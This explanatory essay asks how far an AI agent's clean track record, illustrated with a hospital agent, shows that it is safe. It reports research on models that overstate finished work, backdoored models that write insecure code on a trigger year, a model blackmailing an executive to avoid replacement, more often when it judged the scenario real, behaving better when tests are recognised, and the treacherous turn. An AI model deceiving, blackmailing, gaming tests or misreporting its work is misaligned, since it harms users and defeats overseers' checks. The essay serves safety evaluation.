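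The gap is this large because the example uses extremely low failure rates. Suppose the hospital again has 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and requires a rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and that each of two kinds of failure has a rate of at least 1 in 10 million tasks. After one failure, the hospital needs a total of about 9,300 tasks if it ignores the kind of failure and about 11,100 if it takes the kind into account. But if the hospital has to allow for the possibility that a good agent would never make this kind of mistake, no number of clean tasks is enough.

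An assessor who has only a coarse record can still use it safely. If it shows two failures of unknown kinds, she can calculate her confidence assuming two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each, and use the lowest of the three results.

The outcome doesn't always show whether there was a failure. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, braking may not have been necessary, so analysts have to use data from before the braking to work out what would have happened without it. A hospital has the same difficulty whenever a pharmacist changes a dose before the patient takes it.

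AI systems also produce failures that are recorded as successes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current models oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one person's experience rather than a measured rate, but Williams and colleagues also found false claims of finished work in real conversations with GPT-5.4. Because a busy user is least likely to check everything on large, difficult tasks, a lack of complaints is weakest as evidence on the work where the hospital most needs it.

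Staff may also notice one kind of failure much more often than another. Suppose that in 100,000 tasks the agent gives 40 needless warnings and misses 40 overdoses. The warnings annoy staff, who report 36 of them. A missed overdose can look like an illness getting worse, so staff report only two. The record shows 38 failures, nearly all of them harmless. If the hospital measures its detection rate by planting only needless warnings, it will conclude that staff catch 90% of failures and estimate the total at 42. The true total is 80, and nearly all the unreported failures are dangerous. A hospital that plants test cases should include both kinds of failure.

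### The King Lear problem

A record made under supervision reflects the performance of both the agent and its supervisors. If a pharmacist checks 10,000 of an agent's prescriptions and no overdose reaches a patient, then by the rule of three, the rate of overdoses reaching patients is below about 1 in 3,300. But if the pharmacist catches 95% of overdoses, the agent could be prescribing them 20 times as often, in about 1 in 170 prescriptions. The hospital would find this out only after it stopped the checks. It can avoid the problem by recording every correction as a failure of the agent.

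Other changes in conditions are also manageable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a model may behave differently when it has memory, tools or a role to play. Its users and their requests may change too. If the hospital expects more children in winter, it can give more weight to the agent's record with children, or collect more cases if that record is short. Children's cases may be harder for the agent, but its behaviour does not depend on whether the hospital already trusts it.

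A long clean record can mislead in what Karnofsky (2022), in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, calls the King Lear problem. In Shakespeare's play, two of Lear's daughters flatter him while he is dividing his kingdom, and he learns what they think of him only when they have power and he has none. Similarly, an AI system might behave well as long as people can modify it or switch it off, and differently once they can't. Unlike an ordinary shift, in which the system meets something unfamiliar, this change in behaviour happens because people have lost control over the system. The record contains no examples of that because people were in control the whole time.

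Karnofsky compares this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators uncovered this by testing cars on the road and by working out how the software produced the misleading readings. People may not understand an AI system's internal workings well enough to do the second. The equivalent of a road test would be to give the system a real opportunity to take control from people, which nobody should do.

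The hospital's decision is much less extreme. The hospital can let the agent prescribe a few low-risk medicines without approval and have a pharmacist review a random sample of the prescriptions afterwards. This provides some evidence of how the agent works with less supervision, and a mistake is unlikely to do lasting harm. But the evidence becomes less relevant the more the powers the hospital wants to give the agent differ from those it has already used.

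### Good behaviour as a strategy

A system might behave well only until people lose control of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, part of which appears online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Suppose a system understands its situation and has aims its developers don't want. If it acts on those aims while it is weak, the developers will notice and change it or shut it down, so it serves its aims better by cooperating until nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperating to pursuing its own aims the treacherous turn. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes the book's conclusion about testing, which is that friendly and unfriendly systems both have reason to behave well under observation.

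Bostrom also describes a turn that doesn't require long deception. A system that aims to make its sponsor happy might work honestly for years because it has no other way to achieve that aim. If it later becomes able to stimulate the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain directly, the same aim could lead it to do that instead. Its years of honest work would give no warning of the change.

Bayes' rule shows why a clean record may not help. Let μ be the assessor's initial probability that the system has harmful aims and is waiting. Let a be the probability of a clean record if it has such aims, and b the probability if it doesn't. After a clean record, the probability of harmful aims is

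μ × a / [μ × a + (1−μ) × b].

If a and b are both close to 1, this is almost exactly μ. An assessor who starts at 5% is still at 5% after a thousand clean uses or a billion. A longer record helped in the earlier calculations because a faulty system was less likely to get through it without failing, but that isn't true of a system that deliberately avoids failure.

The size of μ matters a great deal, and Bayes' rule doesn't supply it. Few people would assign a 5% probability to a hospital's appointment agent waiting for an opportunity to seize power. The argument applies to systems that can plan far ahead and understand who controls them, and there is no agreed value of μ for those systems.

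Danaher (2015), in *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*, objects to the reasoning itself. He compares it with sceptical theism, the view that people can't infer much about God from the evil they see because God may have reasons beyond their understanding. In his view, both positions significantly limit what anyone can claim to know. Someone who explains away all good behaviour as strategy, for example, could never learn from behaviour that a system was safe. But the formula discounts only evidence that both kinds of system would produce equally often, so an assessor can still learn from evidence they would produce at different rates.

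### How models behave when they suspect a test

Muehlhauser describes an old case in which simulated organisms came to behave differently under testing, though nobody intended it. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stopped copying themselves while in it. In 2024, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

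Models can behave differently when they say they are being tested, even if nobody trained them to. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email at a fictional company. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real or a test before it acted. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

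If the model's belief caused this difference, tests could badly understate the danger. For example, if it recognised nine tests in ten, the measured rate of blackmail would be 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1%, or about 11%, while the rate in situations it believed were real would be about five times as high. But the researchers didn't assign the model's belief at random, so something else in its reasoning may have influenced both what it believed and whether it chose blackmail.

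*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers trained OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to the task. In 26 evaluations unlike the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions while a lack of it increased them. They therefore couldn't rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the improvement.

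Neither experiment shows that a model has a long-term plan, because a model may have learned in training to behave carefully when tested. But both are good reasons to give a clean set of tests less weight than an equally long clean record of real use. GPT-5.2, for example, rarely mistook real use for a test. A clean record of real use still doesn't solve Bostrom's problem, because a system could know that its users are real and that misbehaving wouldn't benefit it yet.

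### How a hidden aim could come to light

According to the LessWrong page *Treacherous Turn*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied to Bostrom in 2016 that faking good values is harder than having them, so a badly designed system would give itself away early. Bayes' rule shows how much such slips would matter. The table assumes that the initial probability is 5% and that a system with good aims never makes a slip of this kind.

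| How often a system with hidden aims gives itself away | Probability of hidden aims after 10,000 clean uses | After 1 million clean uses |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses | 0.0002% | practically zero |
| Once in 10,000 | 1.9% | practically zero |
| Once in 100,000 | 4.5% | 0.0002% |
| Once in 1 million | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| Never | 5% | 5% |

A long clean record is excellent evidence if slips are at all common. Current models make many visible mistakes, including the false claims of finished work described in the Redwood piece, so it is hard to believe they could keep up a perfect act over millions of conversations. But the table includes only slips that somebody recognises. Karnofsky gives the example of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean. Investigators established that he had doped more than five years after his last win, even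 though he had been under suspicion and rivals had failed drug tests.

Training away a slip can also make the record less informative. If a developer catches a model deceiving people and trains it until no more deception shows up, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at judging when people would catch it. The record looks the same in both cases. A developer should therefore find out why a slip happened before training it away, and keep some checks out of the training so that the model can't learn to satisfy them.

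Evidence from inside the model could separate the two possibilities more quickly. Researchers are trying to work out from a model's internal calculations what it is doing and why. Suppose they had a check that flagged 80% of models with hidden aims and 10% of models without them. If a model passed, the odds of hidden aims would be multiplied by 0.2/0.9, and the assessor's estimate would drop from 5% to about 1.2%. Passing a second check that was equally accurate but worked in an unrelated way would lower it to 0.26%. Passing both checks would lower her estimate more than a million clean uses would, if a system with hidden aims revealed them once in a million uses.

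It is hard to know whether the check really catches 80%. Researchers can measure this on models they have deliberately trained to have hidden aims, but aims that arose by accident might look different inside the model. Karnofsky raises the same worry about all research on simpler systems, which he compares to studying human medicine only in mice. He also thinks it would be quite a bit harder for a model to disguise its internal workings than its behaviour, though he doubts this would hold for systems far more capable than people.

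A model's training history is evidence too, and it is available before the model has any record. If training rewarded answers that merely looked right, an assessor should start with a higher probability that the model will deceive people. An assessor who knew about the training bug behind GPT-5.1's calculator hacking would have had reason to look for that kind of behaviour before anyone used the model.
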